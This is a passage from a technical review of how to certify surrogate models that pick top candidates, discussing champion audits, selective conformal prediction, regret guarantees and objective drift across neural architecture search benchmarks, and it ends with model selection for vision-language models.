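The more familiar check is to test random candidates and count how many the surrogate overestimates by more than the tolerance. Suppose the engineer wants at most 1 percent of champions from pools of 100 to be overestimated that badly. Champions of such pools can fail up to 100 times as often as random candidates, so the failure rate among random candidates must be no more than about 1 in 10,000. Establishing that with 95 percent confidence takes about 30,000 random tests without a failure, nearly twice the number of cells in NAS-Bench-201. Testing champions directly takes 299 tests without a failure, which is fewer by a factor of about 100, the pool size.

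Ma and Zhao prove that this factor of $N$ is unavoidable for random testing. A surrogate might give its highest scores to a rare group, 1 candidate in 5,000, that either deserves those scores or is worthless. A random test can distinguish the two cases only when it draws a member of the group. A champion audit finds a member about every 50 rounds, because about 2 percent of pools of 100 contain one and the surrogate then always picks it.

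Random testing can also reject a surrogate that is safe to use. One surrogate for the diabetes model, designed to predict low, overestimated 4.8 percent of random candidates by more than the tolerance, which is hundreds of times the permitted rate. But its measured failure rate on champions from pools of 100 was zero.

A larger random sample would not have distinguished the two ridge regressions described earlier either. It would only have measured their similar error rates on random candidates, 24.7 and 25.2 percent, more precisely. One of the regressions always failed on champions from pools of 1,000, so testing a single such champion would have revealed the problem.

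"Failure" here means an overestimate, not regret, so this kind of audit is useful to someone who plans to report or rely on the predicted value. The floor on true values is more relevant to someone who only needs good candidates.

### Conformal bounds, and how selection breaks them

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put guaranteed bounds on any model's predictions, and it seems to offer a certificate with the same amount of testing. In its simplest one-sided form, the engineer tests 120 random candidates and records how much the surrogate overestimated each. For 80 percent coverage, the engineer takes the 97th smallest overestimate, since $121 \times 0.8 = 96.8$, and subtracts it from each new candidate's score to get a floor for that candidate. A new random candidate's overestimate is equally likely to hold any rank among the 121, so its true value will be at or above its floor at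 least 80 percent of the time.

This argument doesn't cover a champion, because a champion is not a random candidate. Ma and Zhao compared the method with their audit on 16 surrogates. They gave each method 120 true evaluations and allowed a failure rate of 20 percent.

| | Conformal floor | Champion audit |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on random candidates | 12–23% | does not apply |
| Failures on champions of pools of 100 | 0–99% | 4–15% |
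| Average height of the floor, where the conformal floor held for champions | 68th percentile | 84th percentile |

The worst case was a ridge regression trained on the poorer half of the architectures. The conformal floor held for champions on only six of the 16 surrogates, and the audit gave a higher floor on all six. However, this is the simplest conformal method, and its designers gave no guarantee for selected candidates.

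Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, extend the promise to selected candidates. They require a prediction set $\hat{C}_j$ for candidate $j$ to contain the true outcome $Y_j$ with the stated probability, given that the selection rule picked $j$:

$$P(Y_j \in \hat{C}_j \mid j \text{ selected}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Their method filters the labelled candidates by swapping each one with the selected candidate and rerunning the selection rule. If the rule picks the labelled candidate in its new position, that candidate joins a reference set. Given the selection, the candidates in this set are interchangeable with the selected one, so the usual conformal argument works again within the set. The proof requires that the labelled and new candidates be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and that the selection rule not depend on the order of the labelled ones. The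 method allows complicated rules, such as choosing the best set of drugs that fits a budget.

For a rule that takes the $K$ highest scorers, the reference set is the labelled candidates that score above the best unselected one. This works well for large selections. Jin and Ren tested it on 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, with selections of 20 to 15,000. Ordinary conformal sets missed the true label too often at one end of the ranking and too rarely at the other, and which end depended on how the method scored errors. Jin and Ren's sets achieved the stated coverage in every case. They also achieved it for intensive-care patients whose predicted length of stay had looked precise. Ordinary intervals missed the true length of stay too often for these patients, so the method had to widen them.

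A single champion is harder to certify. When one candidate is picked from a pool of 100, a labelled candidate must score above the pool's second-highest scorer to enter the reference set, which happens with probability 2/101. On average, 120 random labels therefore leave only 2.4 candidates in the reference set, but a finite floor at 80 percent coverage requires at least four. The champion audit avoids this shortage because all of its labels are for champions.

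The audit is close to a conformal method applied to champions. A later champion is equally likely to take any of 121 places among the audited ones, so it falls below the 12th smallest at most $12/121$, or 9.9 percent, of the time. This rate is an average over many audits, as conformal guarantees usually are. The certificate's 95 percent confidence instead applies to the one audit that the engineer ran. For a guarantee against overestimates, Ma and Zhao themselves recommend Jin and Ren's method wherever its assumptions hold.

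Other conformal methods deal with changes in the supply of candidates. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, studies designs that an optimiser produces by searching for high surrogate scores. In a synthetic test, ordinary conformal bounds with a nominal coverage of 90 percent covered 41.6 percent. Choi uses the surrogate's scores to give more weight to past errors on candidates like the new ones. The weighted bounds had 99 percent coverage, but only 16.7 percent of the designs passed. According to Ma and Zhao, this guarantee applies to a fresh design, not one picked afterwards by its score. *KMM-CP* (2026), which estimates the weights from data, limits its guarantee to regions where old and new candidates overlap enough for stable weights.

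None of these methods works with labels from the old objective. They correct for which candidates appear, but they learn from the errors $s - f_A$, which may be only weakly related to $s - f_B$.

### Floors on value and guarantees on regret

The engineer can't tell from a floor of 86 percent whether the pool contained a candidate at 94. Regret depends on the best candidate the surrogate rejected, and the champion audit never tests rejected candidates.

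For a guarantee on regret, Ma and Zhao use the champion-inversion rate $q_{\text{sel}}$, which compares each champion with a fresh random candidate at a cost of two true evaluations per round. Since the failure rate can be as high as $N$ times $q_{\text{sel}}$, a limit of 10 percent for pools of 100 requires a $q_{\text{sel}}$ of at most 0.001. If no fresh candidate ever beats a champion by more than the tolerance, 95 percent confidence takes

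$$T = \left\lceil \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \right\rceil = 2{,}995$$

rounds, or 5,990 true evaluations. That is about 50 times the cost of the floor on value. A single inversion pushes the requirement to about 9,500.

For pools of this size, the engineer can instead test every candidate in a few complete pools and compute the regret directly. If none of 29 pools shows regret above the tolerance, the failure rate is below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, since $0.9^{29} = 0.047$. This takes 2,900 evaluations, fewer than half as many as the audit based on $q_{\text{sel}}$. It also passes a perfect surrogate, which that audit may not.

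Both quantities grow in proportion to $N/\rho_0$, where $\rho_0$ is the permitted failure rate, and Ma and Zhao prove that no audit can avoid this growth in the worst case. Their proof takes the half of all candidates that the surrogate scores lowest and divides it into $N/(4\rho_0)$ identical-looking groups. In the safe world, every candidate is worth zero. In each of the other worlds, one group is excellent and all other candidates are worth zero.

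With pools of 100 and a 10 percent limit, there are 250 groups, each with 0.2 percent of the candidates. About 18 percent of pools include a member of the excellent group, and the surrogate almost always fails to choose it. The scores don't indicate which group is excellent, so an auditor has to test candidates from a large share of the groups before declaring the surrogate safe.

The theorem gives the rate at which the required number of evaluations grows, but its constant is small. In this setting, it requires only about 113 evaluations from an auditor who passes the safe world half the time, and about 238 from one who always passes it. It therefore doesn't show that every method needs the 5,990 evaluations this one uses. Ma and Zhao list the gap between the theorem's requirement and their audit's count as an open problem. Their abstract calls the audit "provably optimal in query complexity",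 but that is true only of the growth rate, up to a factor of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

The construction also explains why a floor on value takes so much less auditing. The champion is almost always worth zero in each of these worlds, so a floor of zero is correct in all of them, and the auditor doesn't have to find the hidden group.

Sometimes no number of training labels and audit evaluations is enough to earn the regret certificate. Ma and Zhao simulated sets of 12,000 candidates with known values. On one difficult set, the certificate that needed the least data took 600 training labels and 6,742 audit evaluations. On another, whose values had several narrow peaks, $q_{\text{sel}}$ kept the bound on the failure rate at about 73 percent or higher, even for a perfect surrogate.

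The number of labels needed also depends on which candidates the engineer labels. On the difficult set, labelling only the candidates the model already rated highest took 1,800 labels instead of 600. This teaches the surrogate a lot about its top-rated candidates, but a regret guarantee also requires evidence that the other regions contain nothing better.

### What voids a certificate

The proof of the floor assumes that later champions are drawn from the same distribution as the audited ones, so a certificate expires when anything that shapes this distribution changes. Which parts of the old work remain usable depends on what changed.

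| Change | What the engineer can keep | What needs new true evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| New objective | the audited champions, which are still a random sample of the surrogate's picks | the same champions, on the new objective |
| Retrained surrogate | recorded true values | the new surrogate's champions, except those already tested |
| New source of candidates | recorded true values | champions of pools from the new source, except those already tested |
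| Larger or smaller pools | recorded true values | champions of pools of the new size, except those already tested |

Objective drift is the simplest case, because the surrogate still picks the same champions. The engineer can reuse the 120 champions from the last audit, measure them on the new metric and take the 12th smallest value as the new floor, provided nobody chose the metric after seeing how those champions perform on it. This takes little computing time if the new metric is a corrected test set and the trained networks are still on disk, but it takes 120 new training runs if the metric is accuracy on CIFAR-100. In Ma and Zhao's experiment, every floor renewed for a new objective held.

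Retraining voids a certificate even when the recipe stays the same. Ma and Zhao used the same recipe for predicting low to fit two surrogates for the breast-cancer classifier. The surrogates overestimated 9.0 and 11.6 percent of random candidates by more than the tolerance. The first caused no trouble in deployment, but the second overestimated 30 percent of its champions in pools of 100.

A change in the candidates is harder to judge. Let $\beta$ be the total variation distance between the old and new sources, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of candidates. For pools of $N$ candidates, the failure rate can rise by at most $N\beta$, so for pools of 100 this bound is useless once $\beta$ reaches 0.01. When Ma and Zhao mixed weak architectures into the pools, the failure rate rose much less than the bound allows. Old floors first exceeded the 20 percent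 failure limit at a $\beta$ of about 0.2, where the worst one failed 22 percent of the time. At a $\beta$ of 0.39, the worst failed 27 percent of the time. This is probably because weak architectures usually get low scores and seldom become champions. Ma and Zhao did not test a source that supplies candidates the surrogate overrates, such as a generator tuned to produce high scores. With such a source, the old floor could fail at a much smaller $\beta$.

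Because $\beta$ usually can't be measured, their rule is that any change of source ends the certificate. This is strict, but renewing the floor takes no more work than setting the first one. Frequent renewal adds risk, because ten certificates at 95 percent confidence have up to a 50 percent chance of including a bad one. With the exact binomial risk of 0.1 percent per audit, the total is about 1 percent.

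If a renewal shows that the surrogate now chooses badly, testing its highest-scoring candidates is also an efficient way to repair it. In simulations with deliberately corrupted predictions, Ma and Zhao replaced predictions with true values, starting from the highest scores. Between 50 and 530 corrections were enough to regain the regret certificate. Correcting candidates at random did not succeed in any case they tried, even after 6,400 corrections. The repaired surrogate is a new one, so it has to pass its own audit.

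### Why the surrogate cannot renew its own certificate

True evaluations cost money, so a team may be tempted to fill in missing ones with predictions. Ma and Zhao use an example with two candidates to show how badly this can go. Suppose two networks have true accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, and the surrogate predicts 90 for the first and 80 for the second. In every round, the team records both predictions as if they were measurements. After $k$ rounds, it puts an interval of $\pm 10/\sqrt{k}$ points around each average, and it certifies a winner once the intervals stop overlapping.

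The averages are always exactly 90 and 80. By the fifth round the half-width is 4.5 points, so the intervals run from 85.5 to 94.5 and from 75.5 to 84.5. The team certifies the worse network every time, without having tested either. Intervals for an average shrink because independent errors tend to cancel out, but a repeated prediction contains the same error each time.

The same shortcut would defeat the champion audit. If the engineer replaced the 120 true values with the champions' scores, a surrogate that overestimates would get a higher floor than one that does not. After objective drift, the scores would give the same floor whatever the new metric was. Retraining the surrogate on its own predictions adds no information about the new metric either.

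Ma and Zhao prove that a search may still use predictions freely to decide what to test next and to train further models, as long as it draws its conclusions from true evaluations. A bad surrogate then wastes evaluations but can't make a false conclusion more likely than the stated confidence allows. When they let a search on the diabetes task rely on unchecked predictions from a surrogate trained on poor candidates, the search returned a value of 0.43 for a setting whose true value was 0.34.

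The two-candidate example rules out only treating predictions as measurements. Conformal methods also use predictions in their guarantees, but they use true labels to determine how far to trust those predictions.

### When a floor in percentiles would survive

A floor of 86 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't be reused on CIFAR-100, where no cell in NAS-Bench-201 comes close to that figure. A floor stated as a percentile looks more portable. For example, the audit might show that at most 20 percent of champions fall below the 84th percentile of all candidates on the old metric. To state the floor this way, the engineer needs the true values of some random candidates, which the training labels can supply if they were drawn at random.

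This floor, the 84th percentile, stays the same under any change of metric that keeps the candidates in the same order, such as the switch from accuracy to images classified per mistake. The floor in accuracy points would need converting.

When the new metric changes the order of the candidates, the floor must be lowered. If no candidate drops by more than five percentile points between the metrics, at most 20 percent of champions fall below the 79th percentile on the new one. If 1 in 1,000 random candidates drops further than that, the pool size matters again. With pools of 100, up to about 10 percent of champions could be among those candidates, so the limit rises from 20 to 30 percent.

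A high correlation between the metrics does not guarantee that the surrogate's choices will score well on the new one. In the normal model with a correlation of 0.95, one in ten candidates at the 84th percentile on the old metric falls below the 71st on the new one. The surrogate's top choices may do better or worse on the new metric than other candidates with the same old score, depending on which features produced their high scores.

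Unlike accuracy points, percentiles also depend on the set of candidates. Adding many weak architectures lowers the accuracy at the 84th percentile, even though no network has changed. Like ranks, percentiles also don't show the size of a loss.

An engineer can safely carry over a percentile floor without new tests if the definitions show that the new metric ranks candidates in the same order as the old one, or if someone has already measured both metrics on enough of the surrogate's champions. In the second case, the engineer can use those measurements to compute the new floor directly and renew the certificate.

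## An experiment with one surrogate and three objectives

NAS-Bench-201 lists accuracies for 15,625 cells on each of three image datasets, so researchers can change the objective while keeping the surrogate and the candidates the same. Ma and Zhao used it to test how changing the objective affects a surrogate's choices and the certificates for them.

Ma and Zhao fitted a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a ridge regression with four random seeds each, making twelve surrogates. They trained each surrogate on the CIFAR-10 validation accuracies of 200 cells. They then audited 120 champions from pools of 100 to set a floor for each surrogate that at most 20 percent of later champions should fall below. To measure how many did, they drew 20,000 new pools per surrogate and looked up the champions' accuracies. Finally, they changed the objective to validation accuracy on CIFAR-100, and then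 on ImageNet-16-120, and set a new floor for each with another 120 true evaluations.

| Range over the twelve surrogates | CIFAR-10 (original objective) | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champions below the floor for that objective | 3–10% | 6–13% | 8–13% |
| Champion's average percentile among all cells | 79–94 | 80–94 | 78–93 |
| Spearman's coefficient between scores and objective | 0.59–0.70 | 0.61–0.69 | 0.61–0.66 |
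| $q_{\text{sel}}$ | 0.04–0.15 | 0.04–0.13 | 0.03–0.14 |

All 12 original floors and all 24 renewed ones held. On each of the three objectives, a typical surrogate had a Spearman coefficient of about 0.64, champions near the 87th percentile, and a $q_{\text{sel}}$ of about 0.08. The rank correlations between the objectives were 0.93 to 0.97.

### Whether the correlation missed the change

Ma and Zhao conclude that global correlation is blind to objective drift. In their words, it "does not even register the change of truth", whereas $q_{\text{sel}}$ correctly indicates that the champions are still good. Their experiment doesn't support this contrast. (The calculations below use their published figures, but they are a re-analysis and do not appear in their paper.)

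The champion-inversion rate stayed near 0.08 when the objective changed, just as Spearman's coefficient stayed near 0.64. Both measures compare the surrogate's scores with the current objective, so they should stay level when the scores fit the new objective as well as they fitted the old one. Measuring how much the objective has changed requires comparing the two objectives with each other, and that comparison gave 0.93 to 0.97.

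Those values also mean that the change was mild. If the surrogate's errors were unrelated to the new objective, its coefficient would fall from 0.64 to about $0.64 \times 0.95 = 0.61$. The twelve surrogates ranged from 0.59 to 0.70 on CIFAR-10, so a drop of 0.03 would be hard to see even with a measure that tracked the drift perfectly.

The coefficient could have fallen much further, though. Spearman's coefficient is an ordinary correlation between ranks, and the correlations among three rankings limit one another. If the surrogate has a coefficient of 0.64 with the old objective and the two objectives have one of 0.95, the surrogate's coefficient with the new objective must lie within

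$$0.64 \times 0.95 \pm \sqrt{(1-0.64^2)(1-0.95^2)} = 0.61 \pm 0.24,$$

or between 0.37 and 0.85. A value near 0.37 would mean that the surrogate had learned mainly what distinguishes good CIFAR-10 cells from good cells in general. The measured values of 0.61 to 0.69 rule this out, which is useful to know before relying on the old scores.

Ma and Zhao also argue that a coefficient of 0.64 understates how good these champions are. In the normal model used earlier for two metrics, a Spearman's coefficient of 0.64 between scores and true values puts the champion of 100 candidates at about the 90th percentile on average. The measured figure is slightly lower, at about the 87th. A random choice would average the 50th percentile and a perfect surrogate the 99th. A mid-range correlation can produce a champion in the high eighties because the champion is selected from 100 candidates.

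The correlation is much less useful for telling one surrogate from another. For coefficients from 0.59 to 0.70, the model predicts champions between the 88th and 92nd percentiles, but the actual range on CIFAR-10 was the 79th to the 94th. This supports a weaker version of the claim, that surrogates with similar coefficients can make choices of quite different quality. A plot of each surrogate's coefficient against its champions' percentile would show how weak the link is, but the paper gives only the ranges.

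The champions' percentiles and $q_{\text{sel}}$ measure nearly the same thing, so $q_{\text{sel}}$ is not independent evidence that the champions stayed good. With no tolerance and no ties, $q_{\text{sel}}$ is the probability that a random cell beats the champion, which equals one minus the champion's average percentile as a fraction. For the 87th percentile, that is 0.13. The tolerance excludes narrow wins, which probably explains the lower figure of 0.08.

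### What the experiment leaves open about regret

For pools of 100, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 100 times $q_{\text{sel}}$. A value of 0.08 gives a limit of 800 percent, and even the lowest value in the table, 0.03, gives 300 percent, so the measured $q_{\text{sel}}$ does not guarantee that regret stays within the tolerance.

The actual regret could still be small, but Ma and Zhao don't report it for this experiment, although it can be computed from their table of accuracies. Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend reporting the true failure rate beside the certified limit whenever full ground truth is available, and doing so would have been useful here. They observe that the limit is several times too high on the benchmarks they examined.

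A champion near the 87th percentile can still have substantial regret, since about 2,000 of the 15,625 cells are better. Only the best 2.5 percent of cells are within two accuracy points of the best one on CIFAR-10, and a random pool of 100 contains at least one of them 92 percent of the time. Many champions may therefore have been more than two points less accurate than the best cell in their pool, though the average percentile alone can't show how many.

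Ma and Zhao fixed the tolerance at two accuracy points for CIFAR-10 and give no separate value for the other objectives. If they used two points throughout, an equal $q_{\text{sel}}$ on two datasets is only rough evidence of equally good choices, because the number of near-ties within two points depends on how the accuracies spread out, which differs between the datasets.

### What the valid floors show

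All 36 floors held, which confirms that the simulations agree with the theory but provides little information about drift, because the audit works for any surrogate. A surrogate that scored cells at random would very probably also have passed all 36 times, with floors near the 10th percentile of all cells. An engineer would need the height of a renewed floor to judge whether the surrogate is still worth using, and the paper doesn't report it here.

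Ma and Zhao give no results for the original floors on the new objectives, since those floors are CIFAR-10 accuracies. They could still have restated each floor as a percentile and counted how many champions fell below it on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120, with no extra training. Such floors might well have held, since the average percentiles hardly changed. But whether a floor holds depends on the worst tenth or fifth of champions, and their percentiles could have changed without much effect on the average.

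Every floor held despite bad predictions. In a separate test on this benchmark, Ma and Zhao found that ridge regression overestimated its champion's accuracy by more than two points in 95 percent of pools of 100, even after training on representative cells. If the four ridge regressions in the drift experiment behaved the same way, the accuracies they predicted for their champions were nearly always too high. Those champions still averaged the 78th percentile or better on every objective.

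### A companion test with different candidates

Ma and Zhao also kept the objective fixed and changed the supply of candidates. They took the 34.5 percent of cells with at least two removed edges as a weak group, $A$, and drew each candidate from $A$ with probability $w$ and from the usual source $D$ otherwise:

$$D' = (1-w)\,D + w\,\text{Unif}(A).$$

Since $D$ already contains the weak cells at their natural rate, the total variation distance between the sources is $\beta = w(1-0.345)$. The test used twelve surrogates with CIFAR-10 certificates and four values of $w$.

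| Weight of the weak group, $w$ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the sources, $\beta$ | 0.033 | 0.098 | 0.197 | 0.393 |
| Champions below the old floor | 7–18% | 6–19% | 7–22% | 8–27% |
| Champions below the renewed floor | 6–18% | 6–15% | 6–16% | 6–12% |

The worst-case bound gives no guarantee for old floors even at the smallest of these drifts, about 3 percent, but no old floor broke the 20 percent limit until the third drift. All 48 renewed floors held.

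The companion test reports old and new results in the same unit, so the old floors can be tested directly. It is the paper's only direct evidence of what happens when someone skips a renewal. The deterioration was mild and showed mainly in the worst of the twelve surrogates. Before any drift, the share of champions below the floor ranged from 6 percent for the best surrogate to 17 percent for the worst. At the largest drift, the range was 8 to 27 percent. Ma and Zhao do not say how many of the twelve broke the limit.

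The starting range of 6 to 17 percent differs from the 3 to 10 percent in the objective-drift experiment, although both used the same audit procedure. Chance probably explains much of the difference, since theory predicts an average of about 10 percent with a standard deviation of nearly 3 points between audits. Because of this variation, an audit can happen to set a high floor, and the surrogate then starts so close to the limit that a little drift is enough to exceed it.

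The weak group's average accuracy was 64.7 percent, only about 6 points below that of the remaining cells, which averaged about 71.1 percent given the overall average of 68.9 percent. A pool of 100 normally contains about 66 of the remaining cells, and still contains about 26 at the largest drift. Even if no weak cell ever became champion, the surrogate would have fewer good cells to choose from, so its champions would get somewhat worse. That alone would produce a gradual decline like the one in the table.

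### Losses at the top when the datasets agree

The mild change from CIFAR-10 to the other two datasets can still be a problem for someone who wants one of the very best cells. Dong and Yang found that the three datasets rank the cells of NAS-Bench-201 in broadly the same order, but the correlation between the rankings drops sharply among the top performers. They warn that the best architecture on one dataset may not do well on another.

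Correlation falls somewhat whenever researchers look only at the top cells, as the normal model showed earlier, so the accuracies of the chosen cells are more informative. Dong and Yang ran ten search methods on CIFAR-10 and then looked up the chosen cells on all three datasets. For five of the methods, the table gives the chosen cells' average distance from the best validation accuracy in the benchmark. Each average covers 500 searches, except the one for GDAS, which covers three.

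| Method, searching on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet-16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularized evolution | 0.42 | 1.68 | 1.62 |
| REINFORCE | 0.52 | 1.88 | 1.72 |
| Random search | 0.68 | 2.56 | 2.32 |
| BOHB | 0.79 | 2.75 | 2.51 |
| GDAS | 1.72 | 2.15 | 5.18 |

If losses of up to two points are acceptable, all five average losses on CIFAR-10 are acceptable. On the other datasets, only regularized evolution, which repeatedly alters and retests good cells, and REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, stay within that limit. The results also became less predictable. For regularized evolution, the standard deviation between searches rose from 0.31 points on CIFAR-10 to 1.12 on CIFAR-100.

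The change of dataset explains only part of the difference. Accuracies are more spread out on the harder datasets, so even a search run on CIFAR-100 would probably lose more points on that dataset than a search run on CIFAR-10 loses on CIFAR-10. But an engineer who had accepted a loss of two accuracy points would still lose more than that after switching datasets, even though the correlation between the objectives is 0.93 or more.

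GDAS trains many architectures together with shared weights. On CIFAR-10, its cells were about one point behind those from random search. On CIFAR-100 they were 0.4 points ahead, and on ImageNet-16-120 they were 2.9 points behind. These figures come from only three runs, so they are weak evidence for ranking search methods, but they show that a small difference on CIFAR-10 can shrink, reverse or grow on other datasets.

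Agreement also depends on what varies between the candidates. Dong and colleagues built a second set of networks that share the same cell and differ only in layer width. Five parts of the network each have one of eight widths, from 8 to 64 channels, which gives $8^5 = 32{,}768$ candidates. This time the candidates ranked quite differently across the same three datasets, and the best widths were not the same on each.

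Even so, the widths may not be hard to choose. Dong and colleagues also observed that larger networks tend to be more accurate when computation isn't limited, so a simple preference for wide layers might transfer well even though the detailed rankings don't. That preference would be less help to an engineer with a fixed computing budget, who has to decide which layers to widen.

### Different tasks on the same images

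Changing the task can alter the ranking of architectures far more than changing the images. In *TransNAS-Bench-101*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 7,352 architectures on seven tasks, all using photographs from one collection of indoor scenes. The tasks include naming the objects in a photograph, naming the type of room, labelling every pixel by category, estimating which way each surface faces, and autoencoding (compressing an image and rebuilding it).

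The candidates come in two groups. The first has 4,096 networks that share a skeleton and differ in their cells, much as in NAS-Bench-201 but without the pooling operation. The second has 3,256 networks built from standard blocks, which differ in depth and in where they widen the layers or shrink the image. Spearman's coefficient between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.429 to 0.817 in the second group and was higher overall in the first. In both groups, the coefficients fell sharply when Duan and colleagues kept only the better half of the networks.

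Tasks that sounded similar did not always agree most closely. Naming the type of room and naming objects are both classification tasks, but naming the type of room agreed better with labelling pixels and with estimating surfaces than with naming objects.

Autoencoding had a correlation coefficient of 0.691 with pixel labelling for the networks that differ in depth and layout, but almost no correlation with it for the networks that differ in their cells. The agreement between two metrics therefore depends on the candidates being compared, so an engineer has to measure it on the kind of candidates that the surrogate will choose from.

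### Tasks outside computer vision

In *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) trained all 15,625 cells of NAS-Bench-201 on two problems far from everyday photographs. In NinaPro, a network must recognise 18 hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles. In Darcy Flow, it must predict the final state of a fluid from its starting conditions. The cells' rankings on both tasks were uncorrelated with their ranking on CIFAR-100.

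Random variation in training lowers any correlation between rankings, so it may account for part of the low agreement. Tu and colleagues trained each cell only once per task, and the datasets are small, with 3,956 examples for NinaPro and 1,100 for Darcy Flow. They plot the result without giving a coefficient, so it isn't possible to say how close to zero the agreement would be without this noise.

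A further analysis by Tu and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement is real. They estimated how much each operation, such as a 3×3 convolution or a skip connection, contributes to a cell's performance. The pattern was similar for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-16-120 but very different for NinaPro and Darcy Flow, which also differed from each other. A surrogate that has learned which operations help on CIFAR-10 would therefore give operations the wrong weight on NinaPro or Darcy Flow.

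The percentiles below are rough predictions from the normal model, not measurements. They show what these correlations would mean for a choice from 100 candidates. The last column assumes a surrogate like Ma and Zhao's, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.64 on the old objective and errors unrelated to the new objective.

| Change of objective | Spearman's coefficient between objectives | Percentile on the new objective, choosing by the exact old one | The same, choosing by the surrogate |
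|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 | 90 |
| Between image datasets, NAS-Bench-201 | 0.95 | 98 | 89 |
| Closest pair of tasks, networks of varying depth and layout | 0.817 | 96 | 85 |
| Most distant pair, same networks | 0.429 | 80 | 70 |
| Unrelated objectives | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Ma and Zhao tested only the change in the second row, for which the model predicts a loss of about one percentile point. The champions stayed good, as one would expect with such closely related objectives, but this gives no reason to expect the same from the changes in the lower rows. The model may also underestimate the losses in those rows, because the objectives may agree less at the top than it assumes.

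The same problem affects the choice of a search method. Tu and colleagues compared two methods that search the same large set of designs. GAEA trains all the options together in one network, while TE-NAS scores networks without training them.

| Error (lower is better) | GAEA | TE-NAS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.02% | 24.32% |
| CIFAR-100 images projected onto a sphere | 48.23% | 56.87% |
| NinaPro | 17.67% | 9.71% |
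| Darcy Flow (relative error) | 0.026 | 0.012 |

GAEA leads by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, but the two methods are practically tied because GAEA's results varied with a standard deviation of 1.92 points. A user who chose GAEA for that lead would have gained 8.6 points on the spherical images, lost 8 points on NinaPro and more than doubled the error on Darcy Flow, and the CIFAR-100 results did not predict any of these differences.

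Searching again on the new task worked better than relying on the old ranking. Tu and colleagues also ran the standard search methods directly on NinaPro and Darcy Flow. The methods that train individual architectures on the task, including random search and regularized evolution, performed consistently well on both. These methods don't depend on the old ranking being right, but they require new training runs.

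### Deciding what to transfer

Later work has tried to save some of those runs by transferring only the architectures likely to help. Zhang and Liu (2025) describe a search that runs on several tasks at once and transfers architectures between them in *Multi-Task Neural Architecture Search Using Architecture Embedding and Transfer Rank*. They attribute the poor performance of some transferred architectures to "ranking disorder" between tasks. An earlier method, EMT-NAS, transferred the architectures with the best accuracy on their original task, which makes sense if one expects rankings to carry over.

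Their replacement depends on results from the new task. The search combines each borrowed architecture with others to produce offspring, trains the offspring on the new task, and checks whether they rank near the top of the next generation. The borrowed architecture gets a label of +1 if they do and −1 if they don't. The search then matches each previously borrowed architecture to the most similar current candidate architecture and adds up the labels each candidate receives. A candidate with one +1 and one −1 scores 0, while one with a single +1 scores 1 and has priority for the next transfer.

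Zhang and Liu report that their method searches more efficiently and finds better final architectures than competing multi-task methods, and their tests with parts of the method removed indicate that these transfer scores matter a great deal. But the labels are only indirect evidence about the borrowed architecture, because an offspring also inherits from its other parent. A mediocre borrowed architecture can therefore get a good label if the other parent is strong.

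## Evidence from choosing models, training data and reward models

The searches in the previous section needed a training run to get each true value. Developers often choose among already trained models, in which case they can measure every candidate on the old metric directly. The old metric replaces the surrogate, so there is no prediction error, and regret on the new metric comes mostly from the difference between the two metrics.

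### Vision-language models chosen by their record on other tasks

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text. It can then sort new images into classes given only the class names, without further training. *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compares six methods of choosing among 43 such models for a task that has no labelled images yet. Each method uses the models' accuracy on 22 other tasks, and some also use a short text description of the new one. The study treated each of 22 tasks in turn as the new task, from telling car models apart to grading retina scans.

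The simplest method always picks the model with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This is a very pure case of objective drift because the same models, with the same ImageNet scores, are judged on 22 new tasks. That model was the best of the 43 on four tasks and within two points of the best on nine. It fell more than ten points short of the best on six tasks, including 49.8 points on the retina scans.

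| Method | How it ranks the models | Top-5 recall | Average regret, in points | The same without retina scans | Different models picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet baseline | accuracy on ImageNet | 41.8% | 7.23 | 5.20 | 1 |
| AvgRank | average rank over known classes | 41.8% | 7.35 | 5.65 | 1 |
| ModelGPT | a learned ranker that uses text in place of images | 41.1% | 7.11 | 5.08 | 3 |
| SWAB | the same, plus rankings borrowed from similar classes | 47.4% | 7.39 | 5.40 | 5 |
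| ESR | lowest average regret on the other tasks | 31.8% | 5.83 | 5.13 | 2 |
| TC-ESR | the same, with more weight on similar tasks | 40.0% | 4.66 | 4.78 | 8 |

Earlier work on this problem compared methods mainly by top-5 recall and by a Kendall coefficient over the models that appear in both the predicted and the true top five. SWAB is the best of the six methods on both measures but has the largest average regret. Kendall's coefficient between the methods' ranking by recall and their ranking by quality of choice is −0.83, so methods with higher recall tended to choose worse models.

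That figure needs some care because six methods make only 15 pairs, and two of the methods pick the same model for every task while two more nearly do. The retina scan task also has a large influence, and recalculating the coefficient from the published results without it gives about −0.55. On individual tasks, however, recall was a fair guide. When two methods differed in both recall and regret, the one with the better recall made the better choice about 74 percent of the time. In the remaining cases it lost 3.3 points on average, with a median of 1.8, so a few large losses weigh heavily in the averages. The Kendall coefficient within the top five was a much poorer guide and pointed to the worse choice in 43 percent of comparisons.

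A method can produce a good list of models and still rank a bad one first, as SWAB did on traffic signs. It found three of the five best models and put those three in the right order, but the model it ranked first was 8.7 points below the best. TC-ESR found only one of the five, but ranked it first.

Regret in accuracy points is hard to compare between tasks, because the models' accuracies differ much more on some tasks than on others. Kwon and colleagues also divide regret by the gap between the best model and the worst one that isn't an outlier. The ImageNet winner lost 13.0 points on handwritten digits, which is 27 percent of that range. On a task of estimating distances in computer-generated scenes it lost only 9.1 points, but this was 98.5 percent of the range, so it was close to the worst model available. Someone applying a tolerance of ten points would have accepted the ImageNet winner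 for estimating distances and rejected it for digits.

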